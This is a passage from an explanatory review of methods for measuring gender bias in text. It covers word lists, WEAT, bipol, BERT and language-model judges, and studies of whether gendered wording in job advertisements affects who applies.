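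| Language | All five pairs | One pair left out | One pair alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dutch | −0.27 | −0.34 to −0.15 | −0.38 to 0.24 |
| Estonian | −0.12 | −0.17 to −0.05 | −0.30 to 0.05 |
| Chinese | −0.11 | −0.17 to −0.04 | −0.33 to 0.14 |
| Persian | −0.19 | −0.19 to −0.17 | −0.30 to 0.13 |
| Indonesian | −0.03 | −0.12 to 0.03 | not given |

The last column also covers pairs outside the original five, but leaves out the Dutch pronouns. The correlation stayed negative in Turkish, Italian, French and Portuguese, whichever pair the researchers left out. For the same check in English, they refer to their earlier work.

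Single word pairs are unreliable everywhere, often for reasons unrelated to abstractness. In Dutch, "man" is also a casual form of address, so the words closest to it are insults for foolish men. One Chinese pair for "male" and "female" is common in medical writing, and the words at its masculine end describe sexual health problems. Averaging several pairs works because each pair has a different problem.

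Averaging over word pairs doesn't help if several of them have the same kind of problem. When Guilbeault and Desikan used Dutch versions of all five English pairs, including the pronouns, the correlation changed from −0.27 to 0.22. In Dutch, "zij" means both "she" and "they", and "haar" means both "her" and "hair". With "hij" and "zij" alone, the supposedly feminine end of the scale consisted of words like "we" and "their". Printing the most extreme words would have revealed this problem without looking at the correlation.

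The researchers also checked whether each direction put male words on the male side in pairs that they had not used to build it, such as "king" and "queen". The Dutch direction got all 27 pairs right and the Indonesian one got all ten, but the Indonesian correlation still changed from negative to positive depending on which pairs they used to build the direction. A list can reliably separate male from female words and still produce unstable results when it is used to measure something else. The Indonesian correlation was so close to zero that small changes could reverse its sign, and the researchers count that language as inconclusive.

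The stable results thus have several clear word pairs, none of which dominates, and an effect that is large compared with the differences between pairs. The word "he" dominates the count for bipol's test set, and the effect in the Indonesian result is not large compared with the differences between pairs.

### Why shuffling the labels is not enough

WEAT's own significance test regroups the listed words to check whether the two lists differ by more than chance would explain. Antoniak and Mimno point out that the test uses only words already on the lists. It therefore can't show what score another researcher's words would have produced.

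A flawed list can easily pass this test. The housework list with "mom" and "nanny" would be much closer to female terms than a list for office work, and hardly any random regrouping of the words would produce as large a difference. The test would show that the lists differ, even though part of the difference comes from mistakenly including those two gendered words.

A researcher can even get a lower p-value by adding near-duplicates. With two lists of two words, the p-value can't fall below 1/6. If we add the plural of each word, there are 70 ways to divide the eight words into two equal lists, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/70, or about 0.014. The result can then be significant, although the plurals add almost no new information.

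Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, used a similar test on models that interpret images. They showed the models pictures of workers whose gender was not visible. For each small patch of a picture, their program found the 20 gendered words closest to the model's internal representation and scored the balance of male and female words among them. When they randomly relabelled the listed words as male or female, the signal fell by 98%. The score therefore depends on the words' gender and not just on how the model arranges them, but another list could still give a different score.

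To test how much the score depends on the chosen words, the researchers also drew up two alternatives to their main list, which has 21 words for each gender. One has 28 pronouns and family or role words for each gender, and the other has about 100 first names. The names share no words with the main list, so agreement between those two lists would be good evidence that the score doesn't depend heavily on the chosen words. The researchers report repeating the analysis with both alternatives, and they print the words but not the resulting scores.

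Their strongest check used no word list. They trained a simple classifier to recognise men and women from the models' internal representations of 200 pictures in which the person's gender was visible, then applied it to the pictures in which the gender was ambiguous. Its estimates correlated at 0.52 with the word-list scores. The researchers did not expect a closer match, because the classifier had learned from visible signs of gender that those pictures lack.

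## What word counts miss, and how they compare with human labels and classifiers

A score can stay the same with every reasonable list and still be wrong, because a program that counts words ignores what the writer does with them. A count can go wrong in several ways:

- Some words have several meanings, so "I miss the bus" adds to bipol's female count and "it cost a buck" adds to its male count.
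- Negation doesn't change the count, so "women are not too emotional to lead" scores the same as the claim it denies.
- A writer who quotes a stereotype in order to criticise it uses the same listed words as the person who believes it.
- A man who proudly calls himself queer adds as much to a count of slurs as a stranger who shouts the word at him.
- "Go back where you came from" is hostile but contains no group term.
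- "My grandmother lives in Leeds" has the highest possible gender imbalance, although it expresses no opinion about women.

Rules can fix some of these problems. For example, the program Muthukumarana and colleagues used to score bedtime stories dropped negated words. Criticism is much harder to handle, because the program would have to work out who is speaking and whether they agree with the statement. The usual alternative is a classifier, which learns from texts that people have labelled.

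### A word list and a classifier on the same texts

In 2020, Cryan and colleagues tested both approaches on the same task, which was to tell whether a text fits gender stereotypes or contradicts them. Guessing would be right about half the time. To collect the texts, they asked 1,090 people, mostly paid online workers, to find four each on the internet. Two described men and two described women, with one person in each pair fitting common gender stereotypes and the other contradicting them. This produced 4,333 usable texts.

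Their word list was much better than most. It had 10,602 verbs and adjectives, each scored for how masculine or feminine it seems. Crowd workers had rated about 2,000 of them, and a statistical model estimated the other scores from word embeddings. The program added up the scores of the listed words in a text and labeled the text masculine if the total was positive. The classifier was BERT, trained on 80% of the texts. Both methods then classified a separate 10% of the texts, which BERT had not been trained on.

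| Method | Accuracy (men) | Accuracy (women) | AUC (men) | AUC (women) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word list, rated words only | 58% | 62% | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Word list, all words | 67% | 68% | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| BERT | 77% | 80% | 0.85 | 0.87 |

The AUC is the probability that a method ranks a random text that fits the stereotype above a random text that contradicts it. It doesn't depend on the choice of cut-off, so BERT's lead can't be due to a badly chosen one for the word list. Because the test set had only about 430 texts, the true gap could be several percentage points larger or smaller than the measured 10 to 12, but it is very unlikely to be zero.

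Cryan and colleagues consider the comparison fair because crowd workers had judged the training data for both methods. But BERT was trained on about 3,500 texts collected in the same way as the test texts. In this collection, "championship" and "CEO" were typical of men who fit the stereotype, and "makeup" and "YouTube" of men who contradict it. BERT could learn these associations, but the word list could not capture them because it contained no nouns. The study did not include a list with weights learned from the same texts, which would have shown how much of BERT's lead came from context and how much from training on similar material.

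Eisenstein (2016), in *Unsupervised Learning for Lexicon-Based Classification*, explains that trained classifiers usually do better than plain counting because counting treats every listed word as equally strong evidence, which is rarely true. The paper also shows that a program can learn weights for the listed words without labelled texts, from how words on two opposing lists occur together.

The researchers also read every test text that the word list got wrong:

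| Reason for the mistake | Word list wrong | BERT also wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The telling word was not on the list | 8 | 0 |
| The stereotype was in a phrase | 10 | 0 |
| The word described a thing, as in "tiny shadows" | 6 | 0 |
| The person both fitted and contradicted the stereotype | 27 | 4 |
| The text described several people | 10 | 3 |
| The stereotype was subtle or the text lacked the information | 50 | – |
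| The contributor had not followed the instructions | 30 | 18 |

The dash replaces a published figure that must be a misprint, since it is larger than 50. Missing words, phrases and descriptions of things caused only 24 of the 141 mistakes, so a longer list of single words would not have helped much. BERT's advantage is clearest for texts about several people or about someone with mixed traits, where it got 30 of the 37 right.

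More than half of the mistakes (80) involved subtle stereotypes, missing information or bad data. One contributor chose an article about the actor Peter Dinklage as contradicting masculine stereotypes because he has dwarfism, but the article didn't mention that. A method that uses only the article's text can't be expected to classify such an article correctly, so even a perfect classifier would have scored well below 100%.

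Cryan and colleagues also compared BERT with two commercial checkers, Textio and Unitive, on job advertisements. BERT's scores correlated at 0.80 with people's answers about how attractive a job was to women, compared with 0.64 for Textio and 0.54 for Unitive.

### Later tests of BERT

In *An Explainable Approach to Understanding Gender Stereotype Text*, Jeyaraj and Delany (2024) retrained BERT, now an old and small model, on the texts from the 2020 study. It got 75% right, averaged over the two classes. That is close to the original result, although they used a single classifier for both men and women. They did not rerun the word list.

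They also used the short explanations that contributors had given for choosing their texts. Three people labelled each explanation as a stereotype or not, and their agreement was very high (0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The researchers had, however, dropped one of the four batches because agreement on it was lower. People therefore agree well about short, explicit statements, but even on these BERT was right only 78% of the time.

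Some of BERT's mistakes resemble those of a word list. It relied more on gendered words when labelling a text as a stereotype than when labelling one as contradicting a stereotype. It wrongly labelled "She is outside doing yard work" as a stereotype, perhaps because it had learned that sentences pairing "she" with a household chore are usually stereotypes.

*Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) found a related weakness in BERT's internal representations. Predictions of a person's gender from these representations were right for 83% of sentences in which the gender matched the profession's stereotype, but for only 44% of those in which it didn't. For men in jobs stereotyped as female, the figure was 40%, which is worse than guessing. A classifier built on such a model could easily misread the gender in a sentence about a male nurse, while a program that looks up "he" and "she" would get the pronoun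 right.

### What bipol's classifier learned to call biased

To avoid counting neutral mentions, Bipol first uses a classifier to pick out the biased texts. How well this works depends on the classifier's training data.

Alkhaled and colleagues used nearly 2 million texts, most of them online comments that people had rated for toxicity. They labelled a comment as biased if its toxicity score was at least 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and did the same with offensiveness scores for a smaller collection of posts and jokes. They argue for this low threshold on the grounds that 0.1 can represent 494 of 4,936 raters, whose opinion it seems wrong to dismiss. But comments typically had between three and ten raters, so if each rater answers yes or no, a single yes is enough to label a comment as biased.

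For example, they consider one comment biased despite its fairly low score. The commenter predicts that Democrats will "moan, wail, and scream" when Alaska's oil money runs out. This is rude about a political party, but it has nothing to do with gender, race or religion, the only axes that bipol's word lists cover.

To test the assumption that toxic comments are biased, Pagliai and colleagues asked three people to label 200 random texts from the training data. All three agreed on about half of the texts, compared with the quarter we would expect from coin flips. The researchers conclude that toxic comments contain bias. Some certainly do, but that doesn't make a toxicity score of 0.1 a good test for bias.

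The classifiers also make mistakes when judged by their own labels. In the original study, about 20% of the test texts they flagged as biased were false positives, and one classifier missed 40% of the texts that were supposed to be biased. On a different dataset, which has no bias labels, another classifier flagged "the boy got a black eye" and "the woman dangled the biscuit above the dog" as biased, which the researchers themselves consider mistakes. Pagliai and colleagues trained versions in five languages, and between 26% and 28% of the texts these flagged as biased were false positives.

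These percentages come from collections in which about a third of the texts counted as biased. In a collection with less bias, false positives make up a larger share of the texts labelled biased. The published scores for the English version imply that it found about 67% of the 32,338 biased comments in the validation data and wrongly labelled about 7,700 of the 69,649 unbiased ones, or 11%. When Pagliai and colleagues ran it on six other English datasets, it labelled between 3% and 10% of the texts as biased. With an 11% false positive rate, even a dataset with no bias could produce these figures. The classifier may make fewer false positives on news or encyclopedia text than on angry comments, but someone would have to label a sample by hand to find out.

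### Ten datasets scored with and without the classifier

Pagliai and colleagues scored ten datasets commonly used to test language software, both with bipol and with the word lists alone. The word-list score covers all texts instead of only those the classifier labelled as biased.

| Dataset | Share labelled biased | Word-list score in those texts | Bipol | Word lists alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
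| CB (English) | 0.096 | 0.875 | 0.084 | 0.880 |
| CoLA (English) | 0.101 | 0.943 | 0.095 | 0.958 |
| ReCoRD (English) | 0.094 | 0.852 | 0.025 | 0.829 |
| MRPC (English) | 0.048 | 0.944 | 0.045 | 0.957 |
| MNLI (English) | 0.063 | 0.833 | 0.053 | 0.965 |
| QNLI (English) | 0.030 | 0.933 | 0.028 | 0.945 |
| SQuAD (Italian) | 0.014 | 0 | 0.014 | 0.989 |
| STSB (Dutch) | 0.435 | 0.992 | 0.432 | 0.987 |
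| GNAD10 (German) | 0.049 | 0.502 | 0.025 | 1 |
| CB (Swedish) | 0.080 | 0.938 | 0.075 | 0.970 |

The word lists alone give scores between 0.83 and 1, while bipol gives scores between 0.01 and 0.43. The researchers conclude that the word-list score is wrong because it includes unbiased texts. They are right that a score near 1 does not indicate severe prejudice.

The word lists give texts labelled as biased almost the same score as all texts, with a difference of at most 0.032 in seven of the ten datasets. For CoLA, a set of example sentences from linguistics, the score is 0.943 for the texts labelled as biased and 0.958 overall. The Bipol score is only 0.095 because it multiplies 0.943 by the share of texts labelled as biased, 0.101.

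The two scores therefore measure different things. If every text in a dataset mentions only men and the classifier labels 5% of them as biased, the word lists give a score of 1 and bipol gives 0.05. The first score shows how one-sided the mentions are, while the second mostly reflects how rarely the classifier found bias. Deciding which score better measures prejudice would require human labels for texts from the ten datasets, and the researchers did not collect any.

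The table's bipol score for ReCoRD, a reading-comprehension dataset, also looks wrong, because 0.094 × 0.852 is 0.080, not 0.025. The printed figure matches the one for the German dataset, so it could be a copying error. With the correct product, ReCoRD would have the third-highest bipol score of the six English datasets instead of the lowest.

The German word-list score of 1 can't be right either if it is an average over the same articles. The articles labelled as biased make up 4.9% of the total and average 0.502, so the overall average can be at most 0.951 + 0.049 × 0.502 = 0.976. Perhaps one calculation left out articles without listed words and the other counted them as 0.

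### A lexicon whose terms rarely occur

*MABPD* (Joshi, Dhyani and colleagues, 2026) does use texts with expert labels. It describes a system built to detect slanted language in the news, a broader problem than bias about social groups. Part of the system is a lexicon of 449 terms that the researchers wrote themselves, with scores from about 0.6 for mild terms to 0.9 and above for very strong ones. They compared it with 4,121 sentences from news articles, 2,299 of which experts had labelled as biased.

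Three quarters of the terms (336 of 449) occur in none of the sentences. For 48 of the others, a term's score had a correlation of 0.27 with the share of sentences containing it that experts had labelled as biased. This is just short of statistical significance. With only 48 terms, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.01 to 0.52, so the scores could be almost useless or moderately good.

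Joshi and colleagues reasonably present these figures as evidence that they did not copy terms or scores from the test data. But the figures are discouraging for anyone who wants to use the lexicon alone, because only 1,173 of the sentences contain a listed term. Even if experts had labelled all of those as biased, the lexicon would miss 1,126 biased sentences, and a program that used it to separate biased from neutral sentences would be right at most 73% of the time.

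Human labels have limits too. The paper cites earlier research that measured how well people agree about which words in the news are biased. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, crowd workers scored 0.14 and trained experts 0.42. A low correlation with such labels can therefore be partly due to the labels themselves.

### Language models as judges

A language model can read a whole text and judge it without special training. In Joshi and colleagues' system, three copies of Llama 3.3 70B look for loaded language, evidence and framing, and debate the unclear cases. The system ignores a claim that a sentence is biased unless the model quotes a phrase from that sentence.

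The system was right on 83.5% of 1,000 of the expert-labelled sentences, compared with 73% at best for the lexicon. RoBERTa, a relative of BERT trained on the other 3,121 sentences, was right 81.9% of the time. The best of the trained classifiers scored slightly higher than the system (84.1 against 83.4) on a measure that averages over biased and neutral sentences. The gap was wider on a second collection, 644 news articles labelled for extreme partisanship, where the best of the trained classifiers was right 82.2% of the time and the system 75.0%.

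The set-up matters a lot, since removing the debate lowered the system's score by up to 10.6 points with the same model. Llama 3.3 is now old, so these results probably understate what a current model can do.

*Does the judge react to gendered words?*

In *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026) asked 13 language models to write pairs of persuasive messages, changing only whether the recipient was male or female. GPT-4o compared the two messages in 19 categories, such as "affectionate" and "direct", on a scale from −3 to 3. It generally rated messages to women as warmer and more emotional, and messages to men as more direct and assertive.

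A judge might prefer whichever text comes first. To cancel out this preference, the researchers had it compare each pair in both orders, subtracted the second score from the first and halved the result. If a judge always gives the first text 1 point too many, those extra points add ½ × (1 − 1) = 0 to the final score.

A judge might also call a message warm just because it contains the word "sister". To check this, the researchers replaced the gendered words in one model's texts with neutral ones and had GPT-4o judge them again. The order of the 19 categories hardly changed, with rank correlations of 0.991 for messages and 0.987 for political arguments.

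This is good evidence that gendered words did not produce the pattern, but the correlations would be just as high if neutral words had halved every difference. Future tests of this kind should also report the average differences before and after the switch to neutral words.

Human readers also found the messages to women warmer and those to men more assertive. A simple word comparison gave the same result, with "family", "support" and "understand" typical of texts for women, and "individual", "freedom" and "lead" typical of texts for men. Neither check measures how often the judge is right about a single pair of texts.

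*Repeatability, cost and explanation*

A word list gives the same score every time it is run on the same text. The system from Joshi and colleagues came close, with a difference of less than 0.1 points between two runs. Changing the judge model makes more difference. When Pauli and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-72B, the rank correlations with the original results were 0.85 for messages and 0.81 for arguments. A fair comparison would also consider the effect of changing the word list, which can even reverse a result.

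Counting words in thousands of texts costs almost nothing. For the messages alone, GPT-4o had to make about 3,900 comparisons, covering 150 pairs for each of 13 models, each in two orders. Joshi and colleagues had their system analyse each sentence once instead of up to five times to save money. Trained classifiers can also need a lot of computing power. Pagliai and colleagues needed about six hours for each pass through the training data in each language, and scored only the first 1,000 texts of most datasets because they lacked the computing power for more.

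Word-list scores are the easiest to explain, since anyone can see which words produced them. Eisenstein points out that people without technical training can correct a list that works badly. Bipol's scores are only partly explainable in this way, because its word counts show which words are behind the imbalance but not why the classifier labelled a text as biased. One classifier labelled the WinoBias sentence about the lazy guard as biased with either pronoun, so something other than the pronoun may have determined the label. A language model can give reasons and quote the text, which helps a reader check its verdict, but those may not be the reasons it reached that verdict.

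### When a list is still the better tool

A word list works well when the question is about the words themselves. *Guilt by Association* (2026) used keyword lists to sort language models' answers into male, female and neutral. The researchers then had the language model Claude check 18,240 of the answers, and it found 57 mistakes (0.31%). All 57 were answers that named a gender but were labelled neutral, mostly because the lists lacked plurals such as "women". Claude may have missed some mistakes, but the error rate is so low that using a language model to sort every answer would have gained little.

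These mistakes are easy to repair, since someone can add "women" and "men" to the list and rerun the program in seconds. *Towards Lexical Gender Inference* warns that words missing from a list drop out of the analysis, so it is worth reading a sample of the texts with no matches before trusting the result.

A list is also a sensible choice when a score must be exactly repeatable or when the people affected must be able to check it. An employer who disputes a job advertisement's score can look up each of its words on the list. A good language model is usually better for deciding whether a text is prejudiced, provided the researcher has compared its labels with human labels for a few hundred of the same texts.

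Word lists and language models can also work together. Joshi and colleagues found it useful to give their models a list of 234 ordinary terms, such as "interest rate" and "vaccination". These terms often appear in political arguments, so models tend to mistake them for loaded language. If a model cites one as evidence of bias, the program discards it.

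## Whether a score predicts effects on people or systems

Suppose a checker finds that 2% of the words in a job advertisement are masculine. This describes the wording accurately as long as the count is correct. Claiming that the advertisement is more masculine than another also requires the score to work the same way for both texts, which it may not if they differ in length or subject. Predicting that fewer women will apply requires evidence of how readers react.

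Hansson and Mavromatakis used their translated list to describe Swedish advertisements and compare employers, but their results would be the same even if job seekers ignored the listed words. The size of a difference between scores is also hard to interpret because, as van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues point out in *Undesirable biases in NLP*, a score that is twice as high may not mean twice as much bias.

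Experiments give the best evidence that a score predicts effects. A researcher can change the wording of randomly chosen advertisements and count who applies, or change a system's score and check whether the system then treats groups differently. Observing that engineering advertisements have more masculine words and fewer female applicants isn't enough, because the work itself could explain both.

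A score can also predict what an author does. Ash and colleagues found that judges who used more gender-stereotyped language voted more conservatively in cases about gender, and were more likely to reverse a lower court's decision if a woman had made it. This suggests the score reflects something about the judges, but not that their wording influences readers.

### Experiments with invented job advertisements

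Most claims about the effects of gendered wording go back to the 2011 study by Gaucher and colleagues. Real advertisements for male-dominated jobs had more masculine words in both of its samples, by 0.40 standard deviations in the sample of 493 and 0.24 in the sample of 3,640. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random advertisement for a male-dominated job has a higher masculine score than a random one for a female-dominated job about 61% of the time in the smaller sample and 57% in the larger one, not much more than the 50% expected by chance.

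The researchers then wrote a masculine and a feminine version of advertisements for six jobs, including engineer, nurse and estate agent. For example, the masculine hospital was "determined to deliver superior medical treatment", while the feminine one offered care "sympathetic to the needs of our patients". Canadian psychology students read them in three experiments:

- 43 students read six advertisements each, three of them masculine, and estimated how many women worked in each job and company.
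- 96 students (63 women and 33 men) read the same advertisements and rated how appealing the jobs were and how well they would fit in.
- 118 women read one version of the estate agent's advertisement and gave similar ratings.

| Readers | Question | Masculine wording | Feminine wording | Gap in standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 43 students | Women's share of the staff | 45% | 51% | 0.24 |
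| 63 women | Appeal (1 to 7) | 4.16 | 4.50 | 0.24 |
| 63 women | Belonging (1 to 7) | 3.98 | 4.31 | 0.25 |
| 33 men | Appeal (1 to 7) | 4.61 | 4.22 | −0.30 |
| 118 women | Appeal (1 to 7) | 3.86 | 4.34 | 0.42 |
| 118 women | Belonging (1 to 7) | 3.71 | 4.09 | 0.39 |

The paper gives the percentages in the first row as 43% and 49%, apparently because it divided by the number of points on the scale (21) instead of the scale's maximum value (20).

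Gaucher and colleagues conclude that wording mainly affects women. But in the second experiment, men preferred the masculine versions by slightly more than women preferred the feminine ones, although the result for men just missed statistical significance in a sample of only 33. A further sample fits the conclusion better, since its 36 women again preferred the feminine versions and wording made no significant difference to its 37 men.

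The researchers think masculine wording put women off because it made them expect not to fit in. Women's confidence that they could do the estate agent's job hardly changed with the wording (4.89 and 4.99), so the masculine version did not simply make the job seem too hard. But the evidence for belonging is indirect, because the researchers randomly assigned only the wording, and someone who dislikes a job for any reason may also say that she wouldn't fit in.

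A bigger problem for employers is that the experiments had no neutral version of the job ad, so we can't tell whether masculine words put women off or feminine words attracted them. An employer who just deletes "competitive" and "determined" is assuming that masculine words put women off.

### The link to inequality

Gaucher and colleagues argue that masculine wording helps keep women out of male-dominated jobs. They base this on social dominance theory, according to which institutions help powerful groups keep their position. According to a rival theory, social role theory, people who write advertisements mention the traits they associate with whoever usually does the job. Advertisements for female-dominated jobs should then have more feminine words. Gaucher and colleagues found no such difference, and they take this as support for social dominance theory.

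The lack of a difference is weak evidence for this conclusion, because a noisy list of feminine words could hide a real difference. The list used here counts "responsibilities" even when it appears in a heading. The experiments also don't show an effect on inequality in the workforce, since no participant applied for a job. The researchers call for tests of actual behaviour and warn that adding feminine words could backfire if employers then expect warmth and reject assertive women.

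### Real postings and real applicants

The best-known test on real job postings found almost no link between feminine wording and the gender of the people who enquired. *The Gendering of Job Postings in the Online Recruitment Process* (Castilla and Rho, 2023) studied a North American recruitment website, using data on 296,000 postings and 487,000 job seekers, according to MIT Sloan's *Altering gendered language in job postings doesn’t help attract more women*. It used word embeddings to score how feminine each posting was. An increase of one standard deviation in this score was associated with a 0.3% increase in the probability that a woman, rather than a man, enquired about the job. If the relationship is linear, that probability would differ by only about 1.2% between a very feminine posting, two standard deviations above average, and a very masculine one, two below.

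Employers had chosen the wording of those postings, so Castilla and Rho also ran an experiment. They offered 2,500 job seekers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, a link to a part-time job as a research assistant. About 1,500 clicked on it and saw a feminine, masculine or neutral description, chosen at random. The wording did not significantly affect women's probability of applying.

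This experiment is less conclusive than the data from the website. If half the people who clicked were women, about 250 women saw each description. If about half of them applied, the difference between two descriptions has a margin of error of roughly nine percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a fairly large effect.

*Debiasing job ads by replacing masculine language increases gender diversity* (He and Kang, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion, based on four studies with a combined sample of 37,920. He and Kang replaced masculine wording with neutral wording of similar meaning, for example changing "entrepreneurial spirit" to "willingness to pursue new and creative ideas". UCLA Anderson Review's *Removing Words With Gender Bias in Job Ads* describes the field studies from an earlier version of the paper.

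One study covered more than 500 postings for male-dominated jobs at a large Canadian employer. Women made up 41% of applicants when a posting had less masculine wording than average and 34% when it had more. That gap is much larger than any Castilla and Rho found, but the postings were for different jobs, and the more masculine ones may have been for jobs that fewer women wanted or had trained for.

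The other study avoids this problem. An investment firm advertised the same entry-level job every month, and the study compared 22 months with the original wording to 10 months with neutral wording. Women's share of applicants rose by 4%, and the total number of applicants rose too. But the firm changed the wording for everyone at once, so a change in the labour market could have had the same effect. Chance is also hard to rule out, because if the study's roughly 3,000 applicants were spread evenly over the months, the margin of error for the change in women's share is nearly four percentage points.

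Hu, Denier and colleagues (2024), in *Language in job advertisements and the reproduction of labor force gender*, found an effect in the opposite direction. They scored 28.6 million British advertisements with a word inventory that builds on the lists from 1974 and 2011, and compared the scores with women's share of the workforce in 189 combinations of industry and occupation. They estimate that a one-point shift towards feminine trait words, on a scale from 0 to 100, lowers women's share by 0.26 percentage points, while a one-point shift towards family-friendly language, such as "parental leave", raises it by 0.31.

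To separate cause from effect, the study used the length of each advertisement as an instrumental variable. This works only if length affects the workforce solely through the kind of wording being tested, but the study used length for six kinds of wording in turn. If length matters because longer advertisements mention parental leave, it can't isolate the effect of trait words. The confidence interval for trait words also runs from −0.51 to −0.02, so the effect could be close to zero even if the method is sound.

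The makeup of a workforce may also influence how job advertisements are worded. Hu and colleagues estimate that advertisements for jobs with more women have more feminine trait wording, as social role theory would predict. But they score wording on a single scale from masculine to feminine, so these advertisements may just have had fewer masculine words.

### Experiments with job titles

The largest randomised tests on real advertisements changed grammar instead of trait words. In Spanish, an advertisement for an engineer traditionally uses the masculine "ingeniero" for applicants of any gender. In *Spillovers and Scalability in Job Ad Experiments*, Del Carpio and Fujiwara (2023) had a Latin American technology job board change about half of 2,201 advertisements, chosen at random, to neutral forms such as "ingeniera/o". The advertisements received 104,680 applications.

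On average, the change had no detectable effect on women's share of applicants. The estimate was −0.1 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.4. But when few similar advertisements posted around the same time used neutral language, women's share rose by 3.7 points, from a typical level of about 15%. Del Carpio and Fujiwara think that women treat neutral language as a sign of a welcoming employer, and that it stops being informative once it is common.

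A separate survey of 546 women who had trained for technology jobs supports this explanation. Neutral language made an employer seem more inclusive to them, especially if they had just seen a masculine advertisement. But for the average effect to be zero, the estimates for the other advertisements on the job board must average about −1.4 points. Those estimates are compatible with no effect, but the figure of 3.7 may also be partly due to chance.

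Gorny, Nieken and Trenkle (2026), in *The Gender of Opportunity*, found similarly mixed results in Germany. They randomly changed job titles such as "Entwickler" (developer) to "Entwickler:in" in 1,898 advertisements. The change had no effect overall, but about 50% more women applied for jobs in business and management, and applications from men did not fall. The researchers suggest that a title matters most when job seekers are unsure what an employer is like. In most IT jobs, women may expect a male culture whatever the title, and in marketing they may already expect to be welcome. This is plausible, but the researchers had planned to compare the three fields without predicting which would show an effect.

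*Effects of gender sensitive language in job listings* (Hetjens and Hartmann, 2024) also links some gender-sensitive job titles with a higher share of views by women. However, its data from the German job site StepStone are observational, and employers chose the titles.

A trait-word checker gives "ingeniero" and "ingeniera/o" the same score, so these experiments don't test that score directly. But they raise a problem for companies that sell such checkers. If neutral wording works because it is unusual, it will work less well as more employers use checkers.

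### Why laboratory and field results may differ

The most obvious difference between the invented and real advertisements is the amount of gendered wording. The invented masculine advertisements contained 8.4% masculine words and the feminine ones 0.15%, a gap of 8.25 percentage points. In the smaller sample of real advertisements, the gap between male- and female-dominated jobs was 0.27 points, about a thirtieth as large.

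Gaucher and colleagues reply that their students read at most six advertisements, while a job seeker may read dozens or hundreds, so the total exposure to gendered words is comparable. They also say that some real advertisements do contain up to 8% gendered words. Repeated exposure could explain why a woman gradually loses interest in a whole field, but not why she would choose one advertisement over another with nearly the same wording. A checker's score would have to predict that choice.

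Job seekers also have more information than students do, such as pay, location and what employees say about a company online. Gaucher and colleagues point out that wording could affect job seekers more or less than students, because people who badly want a job might study the wording more closely, or they might apply for everything in their field.

Contrast with other advertisements may also matter, as it seems to for job titles. But contrast can't fully explain the laboratory results, because the effect was largest among the 118 women who saw only one version.

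Cheryan and Muragishi (2025), in *Removing masculine defaults in the hiring process*, defend changing advertisements. They consider He and Kang's study important because laboratory effects don't always carry over to live postings. They also stress that people differ. In one of He and Kang's experiments, the masculine version put off women who identified strongly with their gender but made no significant difference to other women, a pattern that an average over all women can hide.

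Castilla and Rho reply that employers care about the overall result, and that tweaking the language affects it too little to matter in practice. Their data are the stronger evidence on trait words in ordinary advertisements. Removing masculine words takes little effort and may help a little, but a difference of a few words in a checker's score is a poor predictor of who will apply.

### What EU law requires of job notices

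The EU's Pay Transparency Directive, which member states had to put into national law by June 2026, requires employers to use gender-neutral job titles and vacancy notices. It also entitles applicants to information about the starting pay or pay range, and bars employers from asking applicants about their past pay.

The directive sets no maximum score on any word list. A program can help by finding masculine job titles, but a low score on a list of trait words can't show that a notice complies. "Salesman wanted" would get a low score because it contains no masculine trait word. Mihaljević, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Towards gender-inclusive job postings*, ran four commercial checkers on about 160,000 German advertisements and found that they gave different assessments of the risk of excluding people, although they are based on the same research.

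### Changing WEAT scores and checking the application

Developers of language software have used WEAT as a kind of early warning. If an embedding places "she" close to "housekeeper", they expect programs built on it to treat women worse. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested this with hundreds of models. They worked in steps:

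1. Train embeddings on Wikipedia or tweets, using one of two common methods, word2vec or fastText.
2. Measure the WEAT score.
3. Build an application on the embeddings and measure how much better it works for one group than for another.
4. Change the embeddings to make them more or less biased, and repeat steps 2 and 3.
5. Calculate the correlation between the WEAT scores and the gaps in the application.

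They could change the embeddings either by removing up to 5% of the training text, for example sentences that fit a stereotype, or by moving words closer together or further apart in the finished embedding.

One application identified whom a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", "she" refers to the farmer, but a biased program may choose the nurse. The others detected hate speech in English or Spanish tweets. The researchers measured gaps in precision (the share of a program's positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases it finds). They examined 32 combinations of task, WEAT test, embedding method and type of gap.

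| Application | word2vec | fastText |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pronouns, English | moderate positive correlation | no significant correlation |
| Hate speech against women or men, English | none overall | none overall |
| Hate speech against women, Spanish | no positive correlation | moderate negative correlation for precision |
| Hate speech against migrants, Spanish | negative for precision in some conditions | positive for recall in one condition |

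WEAT worked best for pronouns, probably because the pronoun test uses common occupations, much like WEAT's career words. For hate speech in English, the WEAT score alone could not predict whether the gap in recall would grow or shrink. A higher score went with a larger gap if the researchers had moved words in the finished embedding, but with a smaller gap if they had removed training text.

The choice of embedding method could reverse the application's bias. Before any changes, precision in detecting English hate speech was 10 points higher for tweets aimed at men than for tweets aimed at women when the system used fastText, but 4 points lower when it used word2vec.

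Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues therefore advise developers to test the application itself. They still consider WEAT useful for describing human texts, which is a weaker claim than saying it predicts harm.

### Forecasts about language models

These results come from older software. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues left out BERT and similar models, though they doubted that a more complicated model would make WEAT a better predictor. They also noted that programs that write text might behave differently from those that classify it.

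A similar test for current language models would use several versions of one model that get different word-list scores for their stories or letters. Each version would judge the same job applications with only the names changed. If the versions with the most stereotyped writing also treated women and men most differently, the score would be useful as a warning of unequal treatment.

A word-list score may not predict effects on people or systems. Bias in one part of a system may not match bias in another, as Bommasani and Liang found for GPT-2. A hiring program could also treat women and men with equal word-list scores differently if it picked up differences that a trait list misses, like those in the German résumés that Leininger and colleagues studied.

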